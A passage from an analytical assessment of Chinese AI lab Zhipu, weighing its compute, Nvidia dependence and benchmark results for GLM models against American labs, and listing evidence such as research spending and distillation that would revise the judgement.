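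Foreign dependence measures how easily Zhipu could lose its talent, compute and capital, so it shouldn't be added to them as a fourth resource. Subtracting points from the compute score because Zhipu uses Nvidia chips would mix what the company has today with what it might have after a cut-off. It is better to do the calculation twice, once with normal supply and once assuming a cut-off.

### Testing the assessment against the models

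Zhipu's models are much stronger than an assessor would have expected from the size of its fleet alone. Zhipu released six main versions of GLM in about 11 months, and their scores on an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis rose from 32 to 60. Zhipu reports that its model scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding software flaws, ahead of Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. On a related test, ExploitGym, it came third behind the same two models.

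Zhipu reported the CyberGym and ExploitGym results itself, chose what to highlight, and concentrated its effort on cybersecurity, so the results don't show that GLM matches the American models in general. Still, a company with under 2% of OpenAI's compute came close to OpenAI's results or beat them on difficult tasks. The number of releases is less surprising, because several reused an earlier base model and avoided most of the cost of training.

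The same pattern appears across Chinese companies. Epoch AI calculated in early 2026 that the best Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by an average of 7 months since 2023, with gaps ranging from 4 to 14 months. Zhipu is much further behind in compute. OpenAI had about 58 times as much compute at the end of 2025 as Zhipu had in early 2026. If Zhipu's compute grew at OpenAI's rate, roughly fourfold a year, it would take about three years to reach OpenAI's end-of-2025 level.

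This is compatible with *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, which attributed 80–90% of the performance differences among the leading models to training compute. That study measured the compute used to train each model, not the company's total. A small company can put a larger share of its chips into one model, and it can run fewer experiments by copying what has worked for others. It may also train on answers from a rival's model. Total compute is therefore a better predictor of how many ideas a company can test and how many users it can serve than of how good its best model is.

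Epoch AI's median estimates of compute at the end of 2025 were similar for Meta's laboratory (996,000 H100e) and Anthropic (1.19 million). Yet in 2026, Anthropic's Claude models were among the strongest in the world, and Meta's trailed them. This is only one pair of companies, and the estimates are so uncertain that Meta could have had half as much compute as Anthropic. Meta had also rebuilt its research team in mid-2025, so its new researchers had less time to use the chips. Still, the comparison suggests that compute is a poor basis for ranking laboratories whose totals differ by only a factor of two.

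The compute estimate is therefore a poor basis for judging how good GLM is now, but it is more useful for judging future models. Zhipu expects that post-training will eventually stop helping and that further progress will need a larger base model, which it is already training.

### What would change the judgement

The most useful new fact would be Zhipu's spending on research computing in the second half of 2026. Zhipu spent at most RMB1.7 billion on it in the first half, and 80,000 H100e for research would cost between RMB3.5 billion and RMB7.1 billion every six months. If the next accounts show less than RMB3.5 billion, Zhipu is probably still short of the chips for a model ten times the size of GLM-5, however much cash it holds. A much higher figure, if Zhipu paid ordinary prices, would mean it had found a supplier and compute was no longer its main limit.

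The type of chip Zhipu uses to train its next base model matters almost as much. If it trains the model on Chinese chips in a normal length of time, the Entity List and any further American controls on Nvidia would harm the company far less than they now appear to. If the model is late and Zhipu blames unstable hardware, its dependence on Nvidia is greater than its inference cluster suggests.

Evidence of distillation could lower the estimate of the team's talent. If the US agencies published logs showing that Zhipu had trained mainly on answers from Claude or GPT, that would mean less of its recent progress came from its own researchers and American companies could slow it more easily. The estimate would also fall if several people who have worked on every GLM model since 2022 left.
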